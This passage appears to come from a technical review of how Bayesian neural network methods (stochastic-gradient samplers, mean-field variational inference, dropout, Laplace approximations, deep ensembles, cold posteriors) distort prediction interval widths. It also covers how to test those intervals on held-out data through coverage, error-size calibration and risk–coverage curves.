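With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $v = 100$, the sampled variance is 3.59 times the true posterior variance, so the standard deviation is 1.9 times its correct value. Reducing the step size $\epsilon$ to 0.01 cuts the excess in the standard deviation to 12%, but the chain then moves more slowly and may not explore the whole posterior in the time available, which makes the interval too narrow.

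Izmailov and colleagues saw the widening on CIFAR-10. With a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the method's predictions were less confident than HMC's. With a step size of 10⁻⁶, they matched HMC's well on ordinary test images. A user without an HMC run for comparison would not know which step size to choose.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, measured how much the shape of the batch noise affects samplers' accuracy. They added artificial noise to the gradients of ten-dimensional distributions with known variances, then measured the squared error in each sampler's estimates. For Langevin dynamics on a badly scaled Gaussian, the error rose from 0.033 when the noise was equally strong in all directions to 0.328 when it varied from place to place.

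Their remedy builds on a newer sampler, microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo, in which the particle moves at constant speed and the slope changes only its direction. They rescale each weight by the estimated size of its slope noise, which makes the noise roughly equal in all directions. On the same Gaussian, this lowered the two scores to 0.006 and 0.093. On a distribution shaped like a curved valley, with noise correlated between directions, there was almost no improvement (0.070 against 0.074). The practical version estimates the noise separately for each weight, so it ignores such correlations.

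The same sampler has also made full-data sampling faster. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) runs it in several chains and reports sampling up to ten times faster than the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC, with equal or better uncertainty estimates. Sommer and colleagues start each of ten chains from a separately trained network, so the samples include variation both between peaks of the posterior and around each one. However, pooling the chains gives each the same weight, even if one region holds far more posterior probability than another.

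### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The modeller picks a simple family of distributions $q$ and searches for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation, and all the weights are independent. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

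The first term favors weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior. Once $q$ is fitted, sampling networks is easy because each weight is an independent draw from its Gaussian.

The independence assumption can make the interval too narrow or too wide. Suppose the exact posterior for two weights is Gaussian, with variance 1 for each weight and a correlation of −0.9. The data then constrain the sum of the weights fairly well, but not their difference. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

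| Prediction depends on | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| the sum of the weights | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| the difference of the weights | 1.95 | 0.62 |

The mean-field interval is 38% too wide where the data are informative and less than a third of the correct width where they are not.

Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with variational inference in a network with 141 weights. They trained it on twenty points from a wavy curve, leaving out the middle of the range. Compared with HMC, variational inference gave too much uncertainty near the training points and too little in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. In a smaller network, HMC samples showed a strong correlation between two weights that the mean-field approximation treats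 as independent.

Intervals can also become much too wide everywhere. In Sheinkman and Wade's networks with 1,000 or more sigmoid hidden units, which have an S-shaped response, the data had almost no effect on mean-field inference, which returned the prior. They cite a theorem that predicts this for very wide networks of that type. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, mean-field inference gave better coverage than HMC in their wider and deeper networks.

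### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, the user keeps switching units off at prediction time, runs the network perhaps thirty times, and treats each run as a sampled network. This method requires only one trained network and almost no new code.

When the samples come from dropout, the width of the interval depends heavily on the dropout rate, the probability of switching off each unit, which the modeller often chooses for other reasons. According to Osband and colleagues, in a linear model with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on large weights, the spread does not shrink as the dataset grows, whereas a Bayesian posterior would become narrower.

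### Why two common methods miss a gap in the data

Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that mean-field Gaussians and dropout often cannot make the spread grow in a gap between two clusters of training data, although a user would expect it to grow there. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

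If dropout never switches off the inputs themselves, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. A convex function lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points, so the variance inside the gap cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends.

The proof is short. The first-layer weights are fixed, so the signal $a_i(x)$ entering hidden unit $i$ is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. The random output weights $w_i$ are independent, so their variances add:

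$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $b$ is a constant added to the output. Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. That shape is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. If the output weights were correlated, the formula would also contain covariance terms, which can be negative and allow a hump in the middle.

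The result for mean-field Gaussians covers certain lines. Let $r$ lie on the segment between $p$ and $q$. Suppose either that the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both ends, or that the segment crosses a plane where one input is zero, at right angles, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both ends. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

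If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 at such a point in the gap, or 0.1 with dropout, however wide the gap is. Neither a better optimiser nor a different prior can raise these limits, because they apply to every distribution in the family.

A bound like this would be harmless if the exact posterior obeyed it too, as it does in Bayesian linear regression, where the variance is also convex. To check, Foong and colleagues ran HMC on a network with 50 hidden units and two clusters of data. They also computed the exact posterior for an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that allows exact calculation. The two results were almost indistinguishable, and both showed much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. With mean-field inference and dropout, uncertainty was no higher between the clusters than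 at them.

With two hidden layers, the limitation disappears in principle, since Foong and colleagues proved that both families can then match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired. But training did not find these approximations. In networks with one to ten hidden layers, both methods often gave a standard deviation about ten times smaller than the Gaussian process's between the clusters, and somewhat larger at them. Even when the researchers started mean-field training from a distribution with the right uncertainty in the gap, further optimisation removed that uncertainty. They concluded that the training objective is at least part of the cause.

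Choosing training examples by a mean-field network's error bars can work worse than choosing them at random. On a dataset about ship engines with 14 inputs, Foong and colleagues started from five labelled examples and added the one with the largest predicted variance, repeating this 50 times. They measured the final test error on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1. With a Gaussian process, this method gave an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choice. With a mean-field network of one hidden layer, it gave 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choice, and it never selected examples from several clusters that lay between others.

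### The Laplace approximation

MacKay's 1992 method, a Gaussian fitted at one peak of the posterior, is now called the Laplace approximation. Its appeal is that a user can apply it to a network that is already trained. The curvature of the training loss at the trained weights forms a matrix $H$, and the inverse of $H$ is the covariance of the Gaussian. *laplax* (2025), which presents a software library for the method, describes two ways to get from there to predictions. The user can sample weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each, or replace the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights. In the linear version, the spread has a formula:

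$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = J(x)\,H^{-1}J(x)^{\top}$$

where $J(x)$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. With a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for the weight, and if the output changes twice as fast as the weight, the spread is 0.2.

The Gaussian covers only one peak of the posterior, so it leaves out disagreement with networks at other peaks. It can also be too wide, because the posterior may curve away where the Gaussian continues in a straight line. Weights sampled there fit the training data badly. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the linear approximation is often better calibrated in deep networks. But it can be poor far from the training data, where users most need a realistic width.

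The full matrix $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to store for most networks. Gillis and Trappenberg observe that most practical versions therefore treat only the last layer as uncertain. The weights in the other layers stay fixed at their trained values, and in the linear version, fixing any weight this way can only lower the variance or leave it unchanged.

*Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) measures the gap in standard deviation between the full Laplace approximation and versions that keep only some weights uncertain. On the YEAR regression dataset, two new ways of selecting those weights reduced the gap quickly as more weights were kept uncertain. Selecting the last weights of the network, or using an older selection rule, reduced it much less. Last-layer methods are therefore likely to give narrower intervals than the full approximation.

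### Deep ensembles, and spread that collapses in large networks

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and uses the differences in their predictions as the spread, without sampling from the posterior. Each network ends near the bottom of some valley of the loss, so the ensemble includes variation between valleys but none around the bottom of each. The average does not weight valleys by their posterior probability.

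On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles made more confident predictions than HMC. On ordinary test images, though, the ensembles, Langevin dynamics and HMC were all underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. Accuracy was similar, at 90.5% for the ensemble and 90.7% for HMC, and averaging their predictions raised it to 91.4%. An ensemble can therefore predict well even when its intervals differ in width from the posterior's.

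The size of the networks also affects the width. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found less spread in larger networks, both in ensembles of ten networks and in Monte Carlo dropout with 30 samples. This is unexpected, because more weights should mean more ways to fit the same data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the spread fell as the networks grew, for any fixed amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest. The larger networks were also more accurate, so poor training does not explain the result.

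Fellaji and Pennerath then tested whether the spread could identify unfamiliar images by showing the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers. For large networks trained on little data, and for small networks trained on a lot, the spread was lower on the house numbers than on ordinary test images, so using it to detect the house numbers was worse than guessing.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that separately trained wide networks may agree because each one averages over many internal parts, even though the parts themselves disagree. Averaging the predictions of separate networks has a similar effect. The variance between averages of $M$ networks is only $1/M$ of the variance between single networks, so with 64 networks in each average, the standard deviation falls to an eighth. Splitting large networks into smaller sub-models restored some of the lost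 spread, which supports the idea, though Kirsch accepts that other explanations may fit.

In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, wider networks had less spread but separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones slightly better. The smaller spread still ranked the inputs usefully, but an interval depends on the size of the spread.

Neither paper sampled the exact posterior, so the collapse in variance may come from ensembles and dropout rather than from Bayesian inference itself. Fisher and Marzouk's exact calculations support this explanation, because the variance did not shrink under one of their priors. A narrow interval from an ensemble of very large networks is weaker evidence of a reliable prediction than the same interval from an ensemble of smaller ones.

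### Temperature as a control on width

Many implementations also change the width directly, through a number called the posterior temperature, $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. A lower, or colder, temperature narrows it, and as $T$ approaches zero only the best-fitting weights remain. For a Gaussian posterior, the variance is multiplied by $T$, so $T = 0.1$ cuts every standard deviation to 32% of its value. The 90% interval of ±1.16 in the one-parameter problem would shrink to ±0.37 without any new data. This has the same effect as counting each observation ten times and narrowing the prior.

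Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, argued that deep networks need a temperature below 1. With a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, and temperatures below 0.1 improved both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They questioned the value of approximating the posterior accurately if the exact posterior predicts poorly.

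Wenzel and colleagues checked their small-batch sampler in several ways and judged it accurate. In one check, they generated artificial data from the prior, and $T = 1$ worked best, as has been proved for the ideal case. This suggested that the prior or the likelihood was the likely cause of the trouble on real data.

Izmailov and colleagues disagreed. With HMC on IMDB, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and the best probabilities for the test labels of the temperatures they tried, though $T = 0.3$ was slightly better calibrated. They then reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation (training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image) and compared two ways of rescaling the signals inside the network.

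| Rescaling method | Data augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response normalisation | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalisation | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalisation | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Lowering the temperature helped only when the training data were augmented. The altered copies that augmentation adds carry some information that the ordinary likelihood does not count, so sharpening the posterior somewhat may be reasonable when they are used. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone, with the prior alone, and with curation alone (selecting clean examples for the dataset), so augmentation is not the only possible cause.

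The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that Bayesian networks need cold posteriors. A benefit from cooling is better read as a sign that the prior or likelihood does not match the way the data were prepared. (Izmailov and colleagues also found that cooling helped when they added noise to test images, a separate problem.)

A user may have a cold posterior without knowing it. Wenzel and colleagues list earlier papers that used one, in one case because of a programming mistake. In variational inference, practitioners often multiply the Kullback–Leibler term by a factor below one, with published values from 1/2 down to 0.00001. This similarly narrows the interval, because it gives the data more weight relative to the prior. Before interpreting a narrow interval, a user should find out the temperature and this factor, and whether someone chose them to improve accuracy.

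### Checks a user can run

A user can check whether sampling has made an interval too narrow by computing it from each chain alone and then from all the chains together. If one chain gives 9.9 to 10.1 and another gives 10.9 to 11.1, neither has explored the whole posterior, and both intervals are too narrow. R-hat, calculated from the predictions at the inputs that matter, measures how much the chains disagree. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation have no chains, but a user can repeat the training from several random starts and compare the intervals.

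One way to test an interval is to leave out every training example in some range of an input, such as all days between 10 and 15 degrees in a model of electricity use, then retrain and plot the spread of the predictions in and around the gap. The spread should normally be larger in the gap than on either side. If it stays flat, the method may have the defect that Foong and colleagues described, although a prior that strongly favours smooth functions can justify confidence across a short gap. Checking the predictions against the removed outcomes helps to decide, because it shows whether they were accurate in the gap. The spread should also grow as the gap is widened step by step.

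To see how the inference method affects the width, a user can run a second method on the same model, keeping the network, prior, noise model and temperature the same so that the comparison doesn't mix several causes. Dividing one method's standard deviation by the other's at each input shows where they differ. An average over all inputs could hide a method that is too wide at the data and too narrow in the gaps. HMC is a natural reference for a small network. For a large one, a user can compare both methods on a smaller version, although Fellaji and Pennerath's results suggest that widths may change with size.

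A hybrid method can extend this check to larger models. Thiagarajan and colleagues first run variational inference, then use HMC only for the weights that contribute most to the variance and fix the rest. In a model of fluid flow with 172,401 weights, for which full HMC required too much computation, they sampled 28,214, but the average error of the predictions rose from 3.8% to 7.5%.

If two methods give different intervals for the same model, at least one of them is a poor approximation, and it may be the one with the wider interval. A sampler whose chains agree in their predictions is more trustworthy than a mean-field approximation, particularly in gaps between the training data. If the methods agree, that is some evidence that the computation is accurate. Both intervals still depend on the same network, prior and noise model, which can only be tested by comparing predictions with real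 outcomes.

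## Testing the error bars on held-out data

Held-out data are cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the network or to choose its settings, such as the posterior temperature. Comparing the intervals with these outcomes is the only direct way to check their width, since no real network meets the conditions under which width provably matches error. Intervals can be right on average while the narrow ones, which a user most wants to trust, are wrong, so overall coverage (the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals) is not enough. A full test measures overall coverage first, then coverage by width, then the stated error against the actual error, and finally the error rate that remains after setting aside the cases with the widest intervals.

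### Overall coverage at several levels

Overall coverage is the share of held-out outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. With $n$ independent cases and a true coverage of $c$, the measured share has a standard error of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. For 90% intervals and 1,000 cases, this is 0.95 percentage points, so a result between about 88% and 92% is consistent with the stated level. Related cases give a less precise estimate, so a thousand hourly readings from ten buildings are far less informative than one reading from each of a thousand buildings.

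The count is worth repeating for 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% intervals, because one level can come out right by luck. Suppose a network reports Gaussian predictions but the real errors have heavier tails, following a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the 90% intervals contain exactly 90% of outcomes, the 50% intervals contain 59%. The 99% intervals contain only 96.5%, so outcomes outside them are three and a half times as common as the network predicts.

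Haußmann and colleagues plot the measured coverage against the stated level. Points below the diagonal mean that the intervals are too narrow. They also divide each error by its stated standard deviation, a ratio physicists call a pull. If the predictions are Gaussian and correct, the pulls have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mean far from 0 indicates that the predictions are consistently too high or too low, which a coverage count can miss when the intervals are wide.

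Coverage can differ between two quantities even when the method is the same. Kronheim, Kuchera and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Fast SUSY Predictions*, used HMC to train networks that approximate slow physics programs. The programs always return the same answer for the same input, so the data have no noise and the interval to test is the one for the function. If the predictions are Gaussian, 99.7% of outcomes should fall within three standard deviations of the mean prediction. For the production rate of certain particles, 99% did, but for the Higgs boson mass only about 87% did.

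For the production rates, the stated standard deviations were mostly too large, yet coverage fell slightly short of 99.7%, which suggests a few very large errors. The standard deviations for the Higgs mass were too small. Kronheim and colleagues had not tuned the settings of their prior and thought this might explain both problems.

### Coverage by interval width

Intervals can have correct coverage at every level even when their widths carry no information. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, constructed a predictor that has perfect coverage although it chooses its widths at random. The outcomes follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For each case, the predictor draws an unrelated number $z$ from the same Gaussian, then predicts a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with scale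 $|z|$. The outcome divided by $|z|$ follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, so the intervals contain the outcomes at exactly the stated rate.

The 90% interval in this example is $\pm 6.31|z|$. Sorting the cases by width reveals that the narrowest fifth of the intervals contain the outcome only about 53% of the time, while the others contain it about 99% of the time.

In a less extreme case, 90% of 1,000 held-out outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals. The user sorts the cases by interval width and divides them into fifths of 200. From the narrowest fifth to the widest, coverage is 78%, 91%, 92%, 94% and 95%.

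The standard error for 200 cases is 2.1 percentage points, so coverage in the narrowest fifth is about 5.7 standard errors below 90%. These intervals miss 44 outcomes when they should miss 20. The other 800 miss 56 when they should miss 80, so the total is 100 misses, as expected for 90% coverage. Someone who checks only overall coverage therefore can't see the failure that matters most when relying on narrow intervals.

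Chance alone makes the worst of several groups look bad. If all five fifths had a true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured figure would average about 87.5%. A result of 78% is far below that, but a low figure from a smaller group can easily be due to chance. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (Boruah, 2026) corrects for this by simulating the lowest coverage that would appear in groups of the same sizes if the method's true coverage were equal in all of them. In a dataset on fatigue strength with 88 test cases in four groups, the worst group would fall 6 to 10 points below the overall figure by chance. In the two largest datasets, with over 4,000 test cases each, it would fall about 1 point below.

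Boruah sorted the cases by predicted value, which can reveal faults that sorting by width misses. One method gave all predictions in a given dataset split the same interval width, so its cases could not be sorted by width. On the fatigue data, its 90% intervals covered 91% of cases overall but only 73.5% in the quarter with the highest predicted strength. A Gaussian process had almost the same coverage in that quarter, 73.2%.

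*Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) distinguishes consistency, which means that the stated uncertainty is right among cases with the same stated uncertainty, from adaptivity, which means that it is right among cases with similar inputs. In *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, Pernot (2023) argues that good consistency does not imply good adaptivity, and that users mostly care about adaptivity. For example, if half the cases in every width group came from old sensors, with 99% coverage, and half from new ones, with 81%, every group would have 90% coverage. But a user with a new sensor would get intervals that miss almost twice as often as stated. The count is therefore worth repeating for any input that might matter, with the correction for chance, since checking more groups makes it more likely that one will look bad by chance.

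If noise makes up most of each interval, sorting cases by total width mostly sorts them by noise. Someone checking whether agreement among the sampled networks indicates a reliable prediction should also sort cases by the spread of their predictions, while still counting how many outcomes fall inside the interval for a new observation.

### Stated error against actual error

Coverage treats a near miss and a huge error alike. Levi and colleagues compare the sizes of the errors instead. They call a regression network calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is also $\sigma^2$:

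$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid \sigma(x)^2=\sigma^2\big]=\sigma^2$$

Few cases have exactly the same variance, so in practice the user groups cases with similar predicted standard deviations. Within each group, the user compares the square root of the mean predicted variance with the square root of the mean squared error. The predicted variance must be the total, including noise, because the observed errors also include noise. The next table continues the example of the 1,000 cases.

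| Fifth, by width | Coverage of the 90% intervals | Stated error | Actual error | Actual divided by stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 78% | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| Second | 91% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Third | 92% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Fourth | 94% | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Widest | 95% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Across all 1,000 cases, the predicted error is 0.60 and the actual error is 0.55, so the intervals look slightly too wide. In the fifth of cases with the narrowest intervals, however, the actual errors are a third larger than predicted. Narrower intervals still go with smaller errors, but the errors vary less than the widths do.

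Levi and colleagues summarise such a table in one number, the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). With $B$ groups,

$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{stated}_j-\text{actual}_j|}{\text{stated}_j}$$

The summary score here is 0.14, which means the mismatch averages 14% of the stated error. A network whose intervals were all about 17% too wide would have the same score but be much safer to use, so the table is more informative than the score.

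Levi and colleagues point out another weakness of ENCE. A network that gives every case the same standard deviation, equal to its overall error, gets a perfect score of zero without distinguishing good predictions from bad ones. They suggest also reporting how much the stated standard deviations vary. ENCE is still in use, but this example shows that *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) overstates what it measures by describing it as capturing the sharpness of the uncertainty as well as its accuracy.

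Noise can also hide a serious error in the spread. The five networks in the first worked example had a spread of 0.14 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, for a total of 0.52. If the true uncertainty about the function were twice as large, 0.28, the total would rise only to 0.57. With 200 cases, the measured error has a standard error of about 5%, so the two totals differ by about two standard errors. Averaging 25 repeated measurements of each outcome would cut the noise to 0.1. The expected error would then be 0.17 if the stated spread were right and 0.30 if it were half the true size, a difference that is easy to detect.

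### What a calibrated spread adds for yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is yes or no, nobody observes the true probability for a single case, so a user has to work with frequencies in groups of cases. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration for this situation. Take all the cases for which the sampled networks give the same distribution of probabilities $\phi$, with mean $\bar\phi$, and let $q$ be the frequency of "yes" among those cases. The spread has to equal the expected squared error of the sampled predictions:

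$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\phi)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$$

Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose the mean prediction is 70% in two equally large groups of cases. In the first group, every network predicts 70%, while in the second, half the networks predict 50% and half predict 90%. If "yes" occurs 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, the overall frequency is 70%, so the predictions are calibrated in the ordinary sense. They are not epistemically calibrated, because $q$ does not match the mean prediction in either group.

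Hoarau proves that a network which meets the criterion has a spread that adds nothing about the outcome beyond the mean. The proof starts by expanding the left-hand side:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\phi)^2\big]=(q-\bar\phi)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$$

The two sides of the criterion are therefore equal exactly when $q=\bar\phi$. In both groups, the outcome must then be "yes" 70% of the time when the mean is 70%. The chance of "yes" is all there is to predict about a yes-or-no outcome, so once the user knows the mean, learning that the networks disagree doesn't change that chance or the chance of being wrong.

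The spread is still useful for choosing which examples to label next. In regression, it also helps predict the size of the error, since a prediction of 10 with a spread of 2 should have a much larger error than one with a spread of 0.1.

The variance appears on both sides of the criterion and cancels, so a spread ten times too small could pass. If the true frequency is 70%, networks that predict 60% and 80% pass, and so do networks that predict 69.9% and 70.1%. The criterion checks whether the mean prediction is right for every pattern of disagreement, although Hoarau presents it as a check on whether the spread is trustworthy.

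Hoarau's practical measure, the expected epistemic calibration error, groups cases with similar sampled predictions and averages the gap between the two sides of the criterion. In a test with two overlapping clusters of points, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated, as expected for a linear model on a problem with a linear solution. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the worst calibration of the methods designed to produce this kind of spread. The forest's calibration error fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50.

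Hoarau then turned MNIST and CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks each, such as "truck or not". On MNIST, the errors were close to zero for most methods. On CIFAR-10, they were at most about 0.01 for Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, a last-layer Laplace approximation and DropConnect (which switches off single weights at random), compared with about 0.04 for the random forest. Bayesian logistic regression's error rounded to 0.00 on nine of the ten tasks but was 0.24 on trucks, which gave it a poor average. Hoarau attributes the poor average to the method's straight decision boundaries, but a failed fit on the truck task seems as likely an explanation.

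The grouping can also distort the measure. Suppose two networks give 60% and 80% for one case and 80% and 60% for another, and both cases fall in the same group. Each network averages 70% over the group, so their disagreement disappears from one side of the comparison but remains on the other. The measure then gives an error of 0.01 even if "yes" occurs exactly 70% of the time. This may explain part of the random forest's score, since its hundred trees can disagree in many ways. A simpler check is to take cases with similar mean predictions, split them into low and high spread, and compare how often "yes" occurs in each set. If the frequencies clearly differ, the mean prediction needs correcting, and the spread can help correct it.

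### Why a good score does not show faithful sampling

Coverage and error size summarize the predictions separately, while the test log likelihood scores the whole predictive distribution at once. It is the average logarithm of the probability density that the model's predictions give to the held-out outcomes, and higher is better. It is a proper score, meaning that on average no prediction can score better than the true distribution of outcomes.

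A high test likelihood does not imply that a method approximates the posterior faithfully, though researchers have often taken it as evidence of this. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) shows why. The exact posterior depends on the prior, and if the prior suits the problem badly, a poor approximation can be closer to the truth than the exact posterior.

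One study compared ten methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on networks of 50 hidden units. In one task, 80 noisy training points came from the curve $y = 0.1x^3$, with none between −1 and 1. One approximation, probabilistic backpropagation, gave the same mean prediction as HMC but had far less uncertainty in the gap. Its test log likelihood was −0.25, better than HMC's −0.42. The true curve runs smoothly through the gap, so the narrow interval happened to improve the score even though it was unjustified. HMC scored worse because its uncertainty reflected the prior, which allowed much wilder curves there.

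Coverage did not distinguish the methods either. Every method's 95% intervals contained 100% of the test outcomes, although their average width ranged from 2.01 to 3.71, with 3.09 for HMC. Noise alone accounts for a width of 1.96, so the narrowest intervals included almost no spread beyond the noise. The test outcomes apparently contained no noise, since some methods had a typical error of only 0.12 to 0.14, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. This probably explains the perfect coverage, because intervals that allow for noise would nearly always contain noise-free outcomes.

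In a second task, where the prior suited the data, the scores were a better guide to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. HMC had the smallest errors, and several approximations with poor uncertainty estimates also scored badly. But a small-batch version of HMC matched HMC's 86% coverage and had a similar test likelihood, even though its intervals were 46% wider on average.

These problems are small and the methods are old, but the same logic applies to larger problems and newer methods. In Sheinkman and Wade's 2025 comparison, HMC predicted a curve better than an approximation that needs less computation, but its intervals contained the curve less often, so the usual scores can also rank methods differently. Yao and colleagues recommend judging the model and the sampling separately. They built artificial datasets on which the model was well calibrated, so that a bad score would indicate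 a problem with the sampling.

A user who cares only about predictions may reasonably prefer an unfaithful approximation that does well on held-out data. The risk is where those data are sparse. A quarter of Yao and colleagues' test points lay in the gap, whereas ordinary held-out data come from the same source as the training data and have the same gaps. If the curve had a bump in such a gap, the narrow intervals would miss it, and the failure would barely affect the score on ordinary held-out data.

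### Error rates after setting aside the widest intervals

A risk–coverage curve tests whether cases with narrower intervals have fewer errors. The user sorts the held-out cases by interval width, keeps the narrowest few per cent, and calculates their error rate, then repeats this for larger shares up to 100%. "Coverage" here means the share of cases kept, not the share of outcomes inside their intervals. An error in classification is a wrong class, but in regression the user has to choose how far off a prediction must be to count as an error, such as more than 1 unit.

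If the widths are useful, the curve rises as the user keeps predictions with wider intervals, but it is flat apart from chance variation if the widths carry no information. In the 1,000-case example, 70 predictions are wrong by more than 1 unit.

| Fifth, by width | Chance of an error over 1 unit, from the stated error | Actual error rate | Error rate when keeping this fifth and all narrower ones |
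|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| Second | 3.7% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Third | 5.4% | 4% | 3% |
| Fourth | 12.4% | 8% | 4.25% |
| Widest | 26.1% | 18% | 7% |

The last column gives the risk–coverage curve. Setting aside the widest fifth of the intervals cuts the error rate from 7% to 4.25%. Despite this improvement, the curve doesn't show the fault that coverage by width revealed, because it depends only on the order of the widths and would be unchanged if every width were divided by ten. The second column does show the fault, since the stated chance of a large error in the narrowest fifth is about a tenth of the actual rate.

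In Kronheim and colleagues' predictions of production rates, excluding the 45 cases whose intervals spanned a factor of ten or more reduced the average error from 3.34% to 3.04%. If these cases came from the test set of roughly 19,000, they made up about 0.2% of it, and their own average error must have been around 130%. In this case, some of the worst predictions did have the widest intervals.

### Measuring accuracy against uncertainty

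The relation between uncertainty and error has to be measured separately for each network and dataset. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the posterior*, trained deep ensembles of three kinds of network on a black-and-white version of CIFAR-10. One kind was fully connected, one convolutional (built to detect local patterns in images) and one attention-based (built to weigh the relations between parts of an image). On ordinary test images the averages were:

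| Network | Accuracy | Total uncertainty (predictive entropy) | Spread (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45% | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| Convolutional | 75% | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Attention-based | 65% | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The spread was smallest in the least accurate ensemble and largest in the most accurate one. The fully connected networks could not represent the relation between images and classes well, so they modeled the remaining errors as noise and gave similar estimates of it. A kind of network with a smaller spread is therefore not necessarily more reliable than one with a larger spread.

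Linander and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with uncertainty within each ensemble, using test images with various amounts of added pixel noise. For the fully connected networks, accuracy depended mainly on total uncertainty, falling as it rose. For the convolutional networks, accuracy depended about equally on total uncertainty and spread. For the attention-based networks, accuracy rose as the spread fell, but at a fixed spread, accuracy was no higher when total uncertainty was lower. The patterns were different on MNIST.

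Linander and colleagues used 10,000 labelled images to turn this into a look-up table. They divided the ranges of total uncertainty and spread into 16 steps each and recorded the accuracy in each of the 256 combinations. They then used the table to pick the images with the lowest expected accuracy for labelling and further training. This improved the networks faster than picking by total uncertainty or spread alone. They accept that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because their method had the extra 10,000 labels to learn from. A table like this is still a good way to decide which predictions a person should check.

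### When to send a case to a person

Suppose a review costs 1, an uncorrected error costs 20, and a reviewer corrects every error. Accepting a prediction with a chance $p$ of being wrong then costs $20p$ on average, so the user should send a case to review when $p$ exceeds 1/20, or 5%. The user should estimate $p$ from the actual error rate among held-out cases with intervals of similar width or, in classification, with similar total uncertainty and spread.

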